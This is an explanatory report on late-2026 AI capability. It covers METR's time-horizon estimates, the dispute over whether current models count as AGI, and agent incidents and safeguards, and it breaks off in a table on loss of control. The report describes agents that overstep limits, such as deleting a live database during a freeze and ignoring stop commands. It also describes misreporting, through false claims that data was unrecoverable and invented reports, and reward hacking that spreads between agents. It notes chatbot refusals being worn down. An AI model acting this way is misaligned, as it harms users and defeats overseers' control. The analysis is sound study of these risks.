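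The human times are uncertain. For 29% of the 228 tasks, METR had no valid timings and used an expert's estimate. The problem is worst for the longest tasks. As of January, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with a 95% interval from 170 to 729.

ErnestScribbler (29 November 2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested how much this matters by allowing for errors in the human times and for people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons changed much more. Counting the failed attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an error that large, a 27-hour horizon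 could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

The trend can hold even if the estimated horizons are wrong. If METR overestimates all the human times by the same factor, every model's horizon is too long by that factor, but the doubling time stays the same. An error that grows with task length would be more serious. For example, METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, whose faster times would make those tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this without more data.

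Choices in the analysis also affect the estimates more as models become able to do most of the test tasks. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one modelling mistake had shortened recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on older models. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) shows that four reasonable curves fit METR's data about equally well so far but give very different forecasts. Moss also argues that the 80% horizons are wrong by a factor of about ten, which would matter to anyone using them to decide what to delegate.

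A fixed standard of 50% or 80% also doesn't account for how often people fail. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* instead proposes measuring the longest task at which a model is still more reliable than the people METR tested. By this measure, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months at a fixed 50% over the same period. The comparison is fair, since an employer must choose between an agent and a person, both of whom make mistakes. But the estimate depends on where the reliability curves for the model and for people cross, and both slope gently, so a small error in either can change it a lot.

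Agents do worse on messier work, however one measures the horizon. METR found that agents' performance dropped substantially when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. Naam found much shorter horizons inside OpenAI and Google, and reports that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. The doubling time may be robust for well-specified software tasks and still be a poor guide to how quickly an office can hand longer jobs to agents.

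## Do today's best systems already count as AGI?

An employer can use a time horizon or a reliability score without deciding whether an agent counts as AGI. But in September 2026 two of the most powerful people in the industry said that AGI had arrived, and researchers looking at the same model disagreed.

### The September announcements

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters at the launch of GPT-6 Astra, "For me personally, I do think we're there", according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*. He left users to decide whether Astra met the definition of AGI, as Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he called AGI "this blurry thing". OpenAI had once expected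 a moment that everyone would recognise, but he said "it hasn't played out like that at all". He thought that either the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold for AGI.

Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, wrote without qualification, "AGI has arrived". The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that OpenAI trained Astra on Nvidia's chips, that Huang's post promised 400,000 more, and that Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. His word alone is therefore weak evidence, though he may still be right. Kahn's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI’* (2026) reports that he had said much the same in March, months before Astra came out. R&D World quotes him as conceding that the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia were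 0%, so he presumably doesn't think an AGI has to be able to build a company like his.

Neither man named a test for AGI, so their statements don't provide an argument that it is here. The Next Web thinks Brockman was referring to OpenAI's phrase "generally smarter than humans", which it attributes to the company's charter. But Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) quotes the charter as defining AGI in terms of economically valuable work, and treats the "smarter than humans" phrase as a separate definition. It also quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

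### The case for yes

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, made the case in 2023, when the best chatbots still got simple sums wrong. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A narrow system does only the tasks its engineers planned for, while a general one can also do tasks nobody trained it for.
2. Language models can do such tasks from a description or a few examples, across many topics, languages and kinds of data.
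3. Serious flaws don't cancel generality.
4. Therefore language models are AGI, although early and flawed.

To support the third premise, they compare these models to ENIAC, a computer from 1945. It was slow and unreliable, but people now recognise it as the first general-purpose electronic computer because its users could program it to do different things. They think that fixing every flaw in a language model, including those that humans share, would produce a superintelligence, which is a different goal from AGI.

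Agüera y Arcas has since told Musser that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader capacity. People who lose language through brain damage, by contrast, may still be able to do mathematics or play chess.

The comparison with ENIAC is good but imperfect. Given enough time, a slow computer can run the same programs as a fast one if they fit in its memory, but a language model that fails at a task may keep failing however long it runs. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also limit their claim to information tasks that can be put into words and have "quantifiable performance". This excludes much of the work that today's systems do badly, such as choosing a research direction.

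They were too optimistic about one practical test. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, had proposed asking an AI to turn $100,000 into $1 million online, and they thought models would probably soon be able to do this reliably. Three years later, Luna was given the same sum to start its San Francisco shop and lost money, although running a shop is a different test.

Four academics at the University of California San Diego, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, put forward a more careful argument in *Nature* in February 2026. Erika Johnson summarises it on the university's website. In outline:

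1. Individual people have general intelligence.
2. No person is perfect or has mastered every field, so general intelligence can't require either.
3. What it does require is breadth, or ability in many domains, and depth, or strong performance within them.
4. Current language models have both.
5. Therefore current language models have general intelligence.

They add that a general intelligence needn't resemble the human brain, surpass people or have a body. Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and this didn't make him less intelligent.

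For the fourth premise, Chen and colleagues use three tiers of evidence, each more demanding than the last. The lowest is adequate conversation, and in a March 2025 experiment human judges took GPT-4.5 for a person 73% of the time. The middle tier includes gold-medal results at olympiads and PhD-level problems in several fields. Chen and colleagues judged that the best models had reached both of these tiers. The top tier is revolutionary scientific discovery, which they don't require because hardly any human achieves it. AI has had some claim to that tier since Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

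Duraisamy, in *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence is here*, singles out their reply to people who say that an AGI must do almost everything "a human" can do. The reply is that this standard doesn't specify which human, and that no person would meet it if it combined the best lawyer, the best surgeon and the best poet.

The reply that people have gaps too works against critics who demand perfection, but not against those who cite abilities that nearly every adult has. People's gaps differ, but hardly anyone forgets each day's work overnight. Human imperfection shows that some gaps are compatible with general intelligence, but not that all of them are.

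Chen and colleagues could answer that a person with severe amnesia can still reason, talk and solve new problems, and that most of us would call that person intelligent. But we wouldn't expect them to run an office for a year without help. General intelligence in the ordinary sense may therefore require less than many people expect of an AGI. *Turing cycles* (2026), a short reply to the *Nature* article, makes the related complaint that the four move from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as though the two meant the same thing.

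### The case for almost

Ethan Mollick first used the phrase "Jagged AGI" in April 2025 to describe OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5. He explained that the models were superhuman in enough areas to change how people live and work, but so unreliable that it often took a human expert to find out where they could be trusted (quoted in Willison, 2025). He said then that he didn't know whether they were AGI.

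By November 2026, Mollick had defined AGI as an AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. He acknowledges that this leaves out physical work, dealing with other people, and most actual jobs, in which using a computer is only one of many tasks. Even by this limited standard, he rates Claude Fable 5.2 as "almost" AGI.

Mollick's evidence comes from giving the model deliberately varied tasks. Fable 5.2 turned a tiny keyboard with a few light-up keys into a games console, although he could find no public instructions for this. It worked out how to control the lights and knob by studying the keyboard's software, and produced six games on the first attempt. It also recreated a literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941, covering all 35 major works on the syllabus. Mollick checked the course himself and with other AIs and found no major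 errors. But when he asked why a poem's rhythm or choice of words mattered, the model wrote confident interpretations without considering what Auden himself had said.

Mollick concludes that the gaps now lie more in taste and judgement and are no longer about simple errors or hallucinations. This fits his own examples and much of Epoch AI's testing, but it probably goes too far as a general claim, because GPT-6 Astra's faulty pilot experiment at Epoch began with a simple error in the settings. Mollick also chose the tasks and judged most of the results himself.

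The label is also not much use for tracking progress, because it fairly described o3 in 2025 and still fairly describes Fable 5.2, a far more capable model.

### The case for no

Two pioneers of AGI research gave Musser different reasons for saying no. Ben Goertzel had been using Astra and found that it did only what he could do himself, but faster. He thinks it lacks a creative spark. Joscha Bach objects to how models learn. He says a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person and would have read far less, yet would learn and reason better.

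Goertzel's objection has become harder to defend since September, at least in mathematics, where AI has proved conjectures that specialists had failed to prove for decades. It may still hold for writing or for choosing which problems are worth solving. The new proofs don't answer Bach's objection, because a model can discover something new even if its training was extremely inefficient. But his standard is very strict, since a system that learned exactly as efficiently as a person would not meet it.

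Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales doubts that Astra matches all human cognitive abilities. He told Information Age he was very confident that someone could find trivial things an eight-year-old can do that Astra can't. He may well be right, but Chen and colleagues would reply that AGI doesn't require every ability.

Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, offer something more definite. In December 2024 Gary Marcus bet Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, that AI would not be able to do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. If Marcus loses he gives $2,000 to charity, and if Brundage loses he gives $20,000. The tasks fall into three groups:

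| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and know when to laugh; answer questions about a new novel; write a short biography or obituary without invented facts; learn almost any new video game within hours |
| Experts | Write a persuasive legal brief without invented cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description |
| The most proficient people | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre discoveries; turn published proofs into a form a computer can check |

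The tasks don't include physical ones, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. Ten separate systems wouldn't count, but some tailoring is allowed, using around $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work per task. A panel of judges will decide.

The two agreed that eight passes would be strong evidence of the "general" in AGI. Fewer than eight wouldn't show that a system lacks generality, and they didn't say it would. Only six of the tasks are at the level of ordinary adults or experts, so a system that did all six perfectly would still need two from the top group. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* complains with some justice that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence. Few well-educated adults could write a Pulitzer-calibre book, for example. The paper also notes that Marcus helped develop the ten-domain definition, whose standard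 is a well-educated adult.

Some tasks in the top group now look easier than others. The team of Claude agents that translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem did a very large version of the last task, but the suggested test requires success on all 20 of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. The Riemann proof is the sort of result the discovery task seems to require, but a mathematician took part, and the bet allows little or no human involvement. The two literary tasks may take longest, though a system could fail both and still win the bet for Brundage.

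Marcus replied to Huang's post within hours. According to Forrester, he wrote that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions" and was trying to settle a scientific question "by corporate fiat". But a forum thread, *On Progress Toward AGI*, quotes him as saying of the model that several reports suggested "a genuine advance".

ARC Prize's refusal to call Astra AGI has led some to suspect that it changed its standard. In the spring, Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* described ARC-AGI-3 as a possible early warning of AGI. In April, ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* stated, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." Five months later, Astra nearly solved the benchmark's games.

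This is consistent with what ARC Prize had said from the beginning, that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. If an AGI must learn any skill as efficiently as people do, a system that fails at simple games doesn't qualify, but success isn't enough because the games leave most skills untested. Still, a critic may fairly ask what result would persuade ARC Prize that a system is AGI. It is considering tests of open-ended innovation and of AI that improves itself, and if those tests become conditions for AGI, most people won't meet them either.

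### Tests that nobody has run on Astra

On 10 September the AGI Society, which has a conference and journal on AGI, compared Astra's results with the tests that researchers have proposed over the years. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) starts from the fact that no test of AGI is generally accepted.

Astra's published scores are uneven. OpenAI reported 97.6% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 (a test of computer use), and 41.4% on AutomationBench. The Society had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, which a system passes by creating something its designers can't explain.

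Nobody has directly tested Astra on some of the other abilities that researchers have proposed as signs of general intelligence. The proposals in the Society's survey include the Coffee Test, in which a machine has to make coffee in a stranger's home, and the Robot Student Test, in which it has to earn a university degree. Brockman and Huang therefore based their claim about general ability on a selection of tests. The missing results don't show that Astra would fail the others, and the Coffee Test is irrelevant to anyone who thinks AGI doesn't need a body.

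The Society also warns against adding together the achievements of different systems. AI systems may collectively have a range of abilities that no single system has. For example, within days of the launch OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had found the proof, and Astra had formalised and verified it.

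### Facts or words?

One way to sort these disagreements is to restate them without the term "AGI". If the two sides then have nothing left to argue about, they disagreed about the word. If they still expect different results from some experiment, they disagree about facts.

| Disagreement | Facts or word? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a system can lack a basic human ability and still be AGI | Word | Both sides can agree on what the system lacks |
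| Bach's demand for efficient learning | Mostly word | Nobody denies that models read far more than people do |
| Walsh's eight-year-old | Facts | Testers could give children and Astra the same tasks |
| Mollick's claim that simple errors are no longer the problem | Facts | Experts could classify the faults in a large sample of work |
| Goertzel's missing creative spark | Both | Someone has to define the spark before anyone can look for it |

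By this test, much of the September dispute was about the word "AGI". Brockman and ARC Prize did not disagree about Astra's scores. Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that no definition is stable enough to judge Astra against, so high scores can't establish that it belongs to a new category.

Whether we call today's systems AGI matters because people attach expectations to the term. Someone who hears that AGI has arrived may reasonably expect a system that can take over a job and get better at it. The evidence on memory and judgement doesn't support that expectation, whether or not one accepts the argument from human imperfection. The evidence does support the more modest claim that these systems are general in a way AlphaGo was not.

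### Does a blurred border mean an empty idea?

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, compares reaching AGI with driving to the San Francisco Bay Area. The destination is clear from far away but becomes vague on arrival, because no single point on the road marks where the Bay Area begins.

AGI can be a meaningful idea even if nobody can say exactly where it starts. Many useful words have vague boundaries. No particular hair makes the difference between being bald and not, yet some people are plainly bald. AGI has clear cases too. A chess program is not AGI, but nearly everyone, except those who think AGI requires a body or a mind like ours, would accept a system that could learn and do any desk job as well as the people who now do it.

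Huxiu draws the opposite lesson from the continuing dispute, arguing that it should have ended if a system had crossed the threshold. It points out that even OpenAI's executives give different answers about how close they are. But people who use different definitions can keep disagreeing long after a system has met some of those definitions. The dispute is better evidence that today's systems are in the border region than that they are on either side of it.

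Irving's analogy makes the problem look simpler than it is. A driver who is unsure whether she has reached the Bay Area is at least near all of it, but Fable 5.2 and Astra are far beyond human level by some criteria and well short of it by others. Deciding whether they count as AGI therefore takes more than choosing a threshold on a single scale. When AI was less capable, breadth, learning on the job, good judgement and the ability to replace a worker looked like one milestone because people usually have them together. They have turned out to be separate, and AI has reached them at different times or not at all.

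The idea was therefore meaningful, but it combined things that now need separate names, which is inconvenient for anyone who needs a yes-or-no answer. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft used to include terms that would take effect when AGI arrived, but Huxiu reports that a fixed period has replaced that trigger. The fixed period doesn't measure a model's abilities, but both companies can agree on when it ends.

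## What goes wrong when an incomplete general system is put to work?

Companies and individuals give AI agents access to files, customers and databases whether or not anyone calls the systems AGI. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved, though Cyera sells protection against such accidents. The count doesn't give an accident rate because nobody knows how many jobs agents finished safely over the same period. Individual cases are more useful because they link particular harms to gaps in planning, memory, reliability and judgement, though few accidents have a single cause.

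### Overreach: a deletion during a freeze

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded a community for software businesses, was testing Replit's coding agent. He had declared a freeze, so nothing on the live system was supposed to change. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted the live database anyway, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he succeeded when he tried.

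The agent also produced an apology and an explanation that it had panicked when a query came back empty. A model generates such explanations afterwards, so they are poor evidence of why it ran the command. Whatever the cause, the agent should have stopped and asked, because a freeze was in effect.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and, according to NDTV, promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation. The company began to separate test databases from live ones automatically, improved its restore function and started work on a mode in which the agent can only plan and chat. Separating the databases is the most important of these changes, because until then the freeze seems to have been only an instruction, and the agent still had the access it needed to break it.

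Newer models overreach less, at least in their developers' tests. When OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible hacking tasks without the usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. But an agent can also cross a boundary because it has misjudged where the boundary is. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) describes an accident in September 2026. Claude Code had instructions to change only a test copy of a project, but a Windows feature that makes one folder point to another misled it, and it deleted about 48,000 real files in 103 seconds, too fast for anyone to step in.

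### A forgotten instruction

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, connected her email to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to". In a post that Willison (2026) quotes, she says this had worked well on a small practice inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which earlier context is replaced with a summary, and the summary left out her instruction. The agent started deleting old mail in bulk. Between 6:01 and 6:03 p.m., she sent three stop commands from her phone, then ran to the computer to shut the agent down.

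Accounts of the damage differ. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), whose summary is AI-generated, puts the loss at hundreds of emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that the agent tried to delete them. Because Yue was running open-source software herself, she had no vendor like Replit that could refund her or switch the agent off.

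The explanation also comes from Yue herself, and it may be incomplete. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had earlier removed every instruction she could find telling the agent to be proactive, and wondered whether she had missed one. Still, her account closely matches what Wang and colleagues found in their inbox experiment.

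Forgetting doesn't explain why the agent carried on after three fresh commands to stop. A stop button therefore has to act on the harness, the software that runs the agent, because a message to the model may have no effect. Poor memory also means the same accident can happen again unless somebody records the lesson in the agent's notes or, better, builds it into the harness.

### Wrong answers among right ones

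Innovating for the Public Good (2026), a US nonprofit, tested seven AI services on 63 close races before the midterm elections and reported the results in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. The nonprofit took its questions from popular Google searches. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated. Some of these mistakes were harmless, but 5.9% of all the answers could have led a voter to miss a deadline, turn up on the wrong day or skip a required step.

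About six in seven answers were therefore right, which is often enough for a user to stop checking. The error rate varied widely by service, with wrong or outdated information in one in three of Claude's voting answers, one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's. Voting questions asked in Spanish got a refusal, an error or no answer 32% of the time, compared with 14% for the same questions in English.

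An earlier study gave a worse figure. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reports that nearly a third of voting answers were incomplete or outdated, though an incomplete answer isn't necessarily wrong. Neither figure measures how many people lost a vote.

*AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of NPR's coverage, includes the companies' replies. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it had compared this interface with the website and found similar results. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes how ChatGPT now draws on information that Democracy Works compiles with state and local election officials. Looking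 up a deadline is much safer than relying on what a model learned in training.

### A neat answer to the wrong question

A test by NPR found weak judgement in chatbots. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reports that they recommended candidates as well as getting facts wrong. NPR invented three New York voters, a liberal, a conservative and an independent, and asked five chatbots whom each should vote for. All five refused at first. NPR then told them that the voter was in a hurry, and within two or three prompts every chatbot except Gemini gave the liberal and the conservative a list of candidates. No chatbot gave the independent a list.

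The lists were tidy and gave the user what they asked for, but refusing was meant to leave the choice to the voter. If a voter is in a hurry, the chatbot can give a shorter answer, but it still shouldn't choose their candidate for governor.

Nobody has measured any harm from this. OpenAI objected that NPR had set out to provoke the response and that few voters use ChatGPT this way. Anthropic said Claude had only applied the criteria in NPR's prompts when making its lists, although the company had recently updated Claude's default instructions on such requests. In one week of September, users asked whom or what to vote for in about 0.01% of US conversations with Claude.

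The same weakness can do more harm in paid work. Lemkin complained that, before the deletion, Replit's agent had hidden bugs by inventing data and reports. If he is right, the agent made faulty software look as if it worked.

### Why users trust the wrong outputs

When a colleague solves a hard problem, we reasonably expect them to manage easier ones. That expectation doesn't hold for a system with a jagged capability profile, and users have few other clues to what it can do. Yue made a cautious version of this inference. She tested the agent first, but on an inbox too small to trigger the fault.

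Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan studied such inferences in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) by showing people whether a question had been answered correctly and asking how this changed their expectations about another question. They used about 19,000 of these judgements, covering 79 kinds of task, to model how people generalise, then estimated how well language models would do on the questions people would choose to give them. Where mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones, because their good answers encouraged people to rely on them for questions they got wrong. The weaker models made obvious mistakes that discouraged people from relying on them.

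Knowing the subject helps people catch an AI's mistakes, but less than one might hope. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 45%. In the 2023 experiment with consultants, GPT-4 similarly reduced their accuracy on the task that didn't suit it.

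Errors also become harder to catch as they become rarer. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search cluttered images, much as airport staff search X-rays of bags. Searchers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Reviewing an agent's work is a different task, but someone who has approved 200 good reports in a row may also be more likely to miss an error in the next one.

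### A thousand cases a month

Suppose an insurer's agent handles 1,000 claims a month. Each takes ten steps, the agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and one uncorrected mistake spoils the claim. By the compounding formula for reliability,

faulty claims = 1,000 × (1 − 0.99^10) ≈ 96

If people review every claim and catch 80% of the faulty ones, about 19 get through. That 80% depends on how visible the errors are:

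| Kind of error | Share caught | Faulty claims that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to see, such as a missing signature | 95% | 5 |
| Mixed | 80% | 19 |
| Hard to see, such as a plausible but wrong exclusion | 30% | 67 |

A second reviewer helps less than the average catch rate suggests, because both reviewers tend to miss the same hard faults. If each reviewer independently had an 80% chance of catching any fault, four of every 100 faulty claims would get past both. But suppose three-quarters of the faults are easy to see and have a 95% chance of being caught, while the rest are hard to see and have a 35% chance. Each reviewer still catches 80% overall, but about 11 of every 100 faulty claims get past both.

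A better agent may also make its reviewers less alert. With 99.9% success per step, there would be only ten faulty claims a month. If the reviewers' catch rate then fell from 80% to 50%, five would get through instead of two. The insurer would still be much better off than with 19, but it would lose part of the benefit.

Errors that every copy of the model shares change the risk more. If the mistakes are unrelated, usually between about 10 and 28 get through each month. If all 96 faults instead come from one misreading of a policy, and reviewers have an 80% chance of recognising it, the expected number is still 19, but the actual number is either zero or 96. Reviewers who miss the misreading in January may miss it again in February, and if they miss it all year, the insurer will have made more than 1,100 wrong decisions of the same kind. Other insurers that use the same model may have made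 them too. The voting test found a possible error of this type: Claude gave registration deadlines for one Michigan district that were later than the real ones, and it could give the same dates to everyone who asks.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Copies of a model share some faults from the start, and agents that work together can also pick up new ones from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) measured this in 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents. Reward hacking means passing a check without doing the work properly. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the tests and told agents to report any task they could not complete as specified. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

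When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file that showed each teammate's last submission and whether the system had accepted it. In the first round, while the file was still empty, 33% cheated. The increase came largely from one sentence in the team's instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of the agents who later saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

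Rejecting a cheat did much less than one would expect to stop other agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw the cheats in the file cheated too. Vaid suggests that agents copy cheats because an "accepted" label works as permission and because even a rejected cheat provides a working method. Most of the agents that copied a cheat chose one labelled as rejected, so permission can't be the whole explanation.

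The habit carried over to new problems within the same conversation. On a second problem with an empty file, 70% of the agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat, compared with 32% of the others. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the rate was 39%, so most of the effect disappeared without the earlier context.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheat in each network. After three more rounds, cheating had risen from 11% to 30%. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. But on the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so cheating doesn't always spread.

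Agents were more likely to ignore an honest agent's warning if the system had already accepted the cheat. After a warning in the team's chat, 82% of agents copied a cheat that the system had already accepted, compared with 20% for a cheat that had no label.

These rates don't apply to every workplace. About four-fifths of the agents used a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Every task was a programming problem with a broken test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But an earlier study by Hu and colleagues found that a different Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so which model cheats more may depend on the setting. Even so, a company that tests one agent by itself may misjudge how a team of them will behave.

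### Ordinary safeguards and what they cost

None of the usual precautions requires a better model.

Narrow permissions limit what an agent can reach, so an agent without the password to the live database can't delete it, whatever it forgets or misunderstands. But somebody has to decide what access each job needs and keep the list up to date, and the agent will sometimes get stuck on a task it could have finished with more access. To avoid this trouble, people tend to grant more access than necessary.

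Mistakes do less damage when actions can be reversed. Cross reports that in November 2026 Claude deleted a syllabus and a year of lecture notes belonging to William Baude, a law professor in Chicago, who had asked it to renumber pages. He recovered the files because Dropbox kept old versions where Claude couldn't reach them. A backup that the agent can delete offers much less protection. Storage is fairly cheap, but someone has to test that restoring works, and a backup can't undo a sent email or a missed voter registration deadline.

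Requiring approval for steps that can't be undone lets a person check them before they happen. The insurer's agent takes 10,000 steps a month. At 30 seconds each, approving all of them would take 83 hours, while approving only the payment on each of 1,000 claims would take about eight. The insurer has to work out in advance which steps need approval, and a person who approves that many payments may stop reading them. The rule must also be built into the harness. Yue had required approval, but only in a message that compaction could remove.

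Software can handle some of the approvals. OpenAI tested an automatic reviewer on computer tasks chosen to provoke harmful actions. The reviewer cut the rate of bad outcomes from 22.0% to 4.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 2.4% to 1.8% for Astra. Astra, the newer model, therefore had a lower rate without the reviewer than GPT-5.6 Sol had with it. OpenAI acknowledges that its safety checks sometimes slow or stop legitimate work.

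Independent checks catch what the other measures let through. They often take more labour than any other safeguard, because someone has to look at good work to find the bad. At ten minutes per claim, reviewing all 1,000 would take 167 hours and find about 76 faulty ones, or roughly one every two hours. Checking a random 50 would take about eight hours and almost certainly include an example of a fault that affects 96 claims in 1,000, though the reviewer must still recognise it. Using a second copy of the same model as the reviewer would take even less human time, but it may miss the same faults. For teams of agents, Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes tests the agents can't see. Removing rejected cheats from the shared file might also help, but nobody has tested this.

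### Are people any more reliable?

Human error and a failed backup caused the loss of an entire edited series of a Swedish reality show, according to an investigation by its broadcaster, TV4. The newspaper *Aftonbladet* had reported in October 2026 that an AI agent deleted the series after a production company gave it access to a server. TV4 found that no AI was involved (Priestley (2026), *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*). The raw footage survived, but the series will come out months late.

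People also make all the mistakes described in this section. They exceed instructions, forget them, give wrong deadlines and copy colleagues who get away with cheating. An employer who rejects an agent because it sometimes fails should ask how often current staff fail at the same job.

The comparison is fair if both do the same work, with the same access and the same checks. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) made such a comparison by randomly assigning people in the UK to research political topics with a chatbot or a search engine. Both groups ended up believing more true statements and fewer false ones, to about the same extent. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, cautions that the results come from one country, a few models and short sessions. The 13.9% error rate on voting questions has no such baseline,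 and would be more informative if compared with the error rate of a search engine or an election office's telephone line.

Comparing the average error rates of clerks and AI agents is less fair when their errors follow different patterns. Ten clerks rarely misread a policy in the same way on the same day. Unlike an agent, a clerk who has deleted the wrong folder will probably be careful for years.

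The cost of each undetected error matters too. Suppose the agent and its reviewers cost the insurer £6,000 a month and let 19 faulty claims through, while experienced staff cost £15,000 and let 10 through. The agent is cheaper overall if each fault costs less than £1,000 to put right. At £200 per fault, the agent's total is £9,800 against £17,000 for the staff, but at £2,000 it is £44,000 against £35,000. The same agent could therefore be a sensible choice for lost luggage claims but not for house fires.

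## Do the gaps make catastrophe less likely?

An insurer can price a mishandled claim, but nobody can price the harms that worry AI safety researchers most, such as an engineered pandemic or a permanent loss of human control over AI. The gaps may make these harms less likely, since an agent that can't keep a café supplied with bread seems unlikely to take control from humans. How much less likely depends on the harm, and on what people and other software can add to the agent.

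### The inability argument

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A particular harm requires a particular ability.
2. The system lacks that ability.
3. Therefore the system can't cause that harm.

The argument is valid, and people rely on it every day. Nobody checks whether a thermostat has bad intentions, because it couldn't act on them. If the argument holds for an AI, its developer doesn't have to show that the system has good intentions or that somebody would stop it in time.

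The argument covers only one harm, one system and one moment, though, and doubts about its premises add up. Suppose we are 95% sure of the first premise and 90% sure of the second. The chance that both are true may then be as low as 85% (0.95 + 0.90 − 1). The other 15% is the chance that the argument gives no protection and safety depends on something else. It is not the chance of a catastrophe, because a system that could cause one may never try.

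### What losing control would take

More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the broadest review of the evidence (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). According to AI Governance Tracker's summary (2026), they concluded that current systems lack the capabilities for a full loss of control but are improving in relevant areas.

People who worry about loss of control usually say it would require four abilities:

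| Ability | What the AI would use it for | Gap in late 2026 | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term planning | Pursuing an aim for months while people respond | Agents rarely step back and revise a whole approach | Claude Fable 5.2 directed more than 1,000 sub-agents for eight days |
| Persistence | Keeping the aim, and continuing to run, after a session ends | Models don't learn from one job to the next, and summaries drop instructions | Notes and searchable sessions can preserve an aim |
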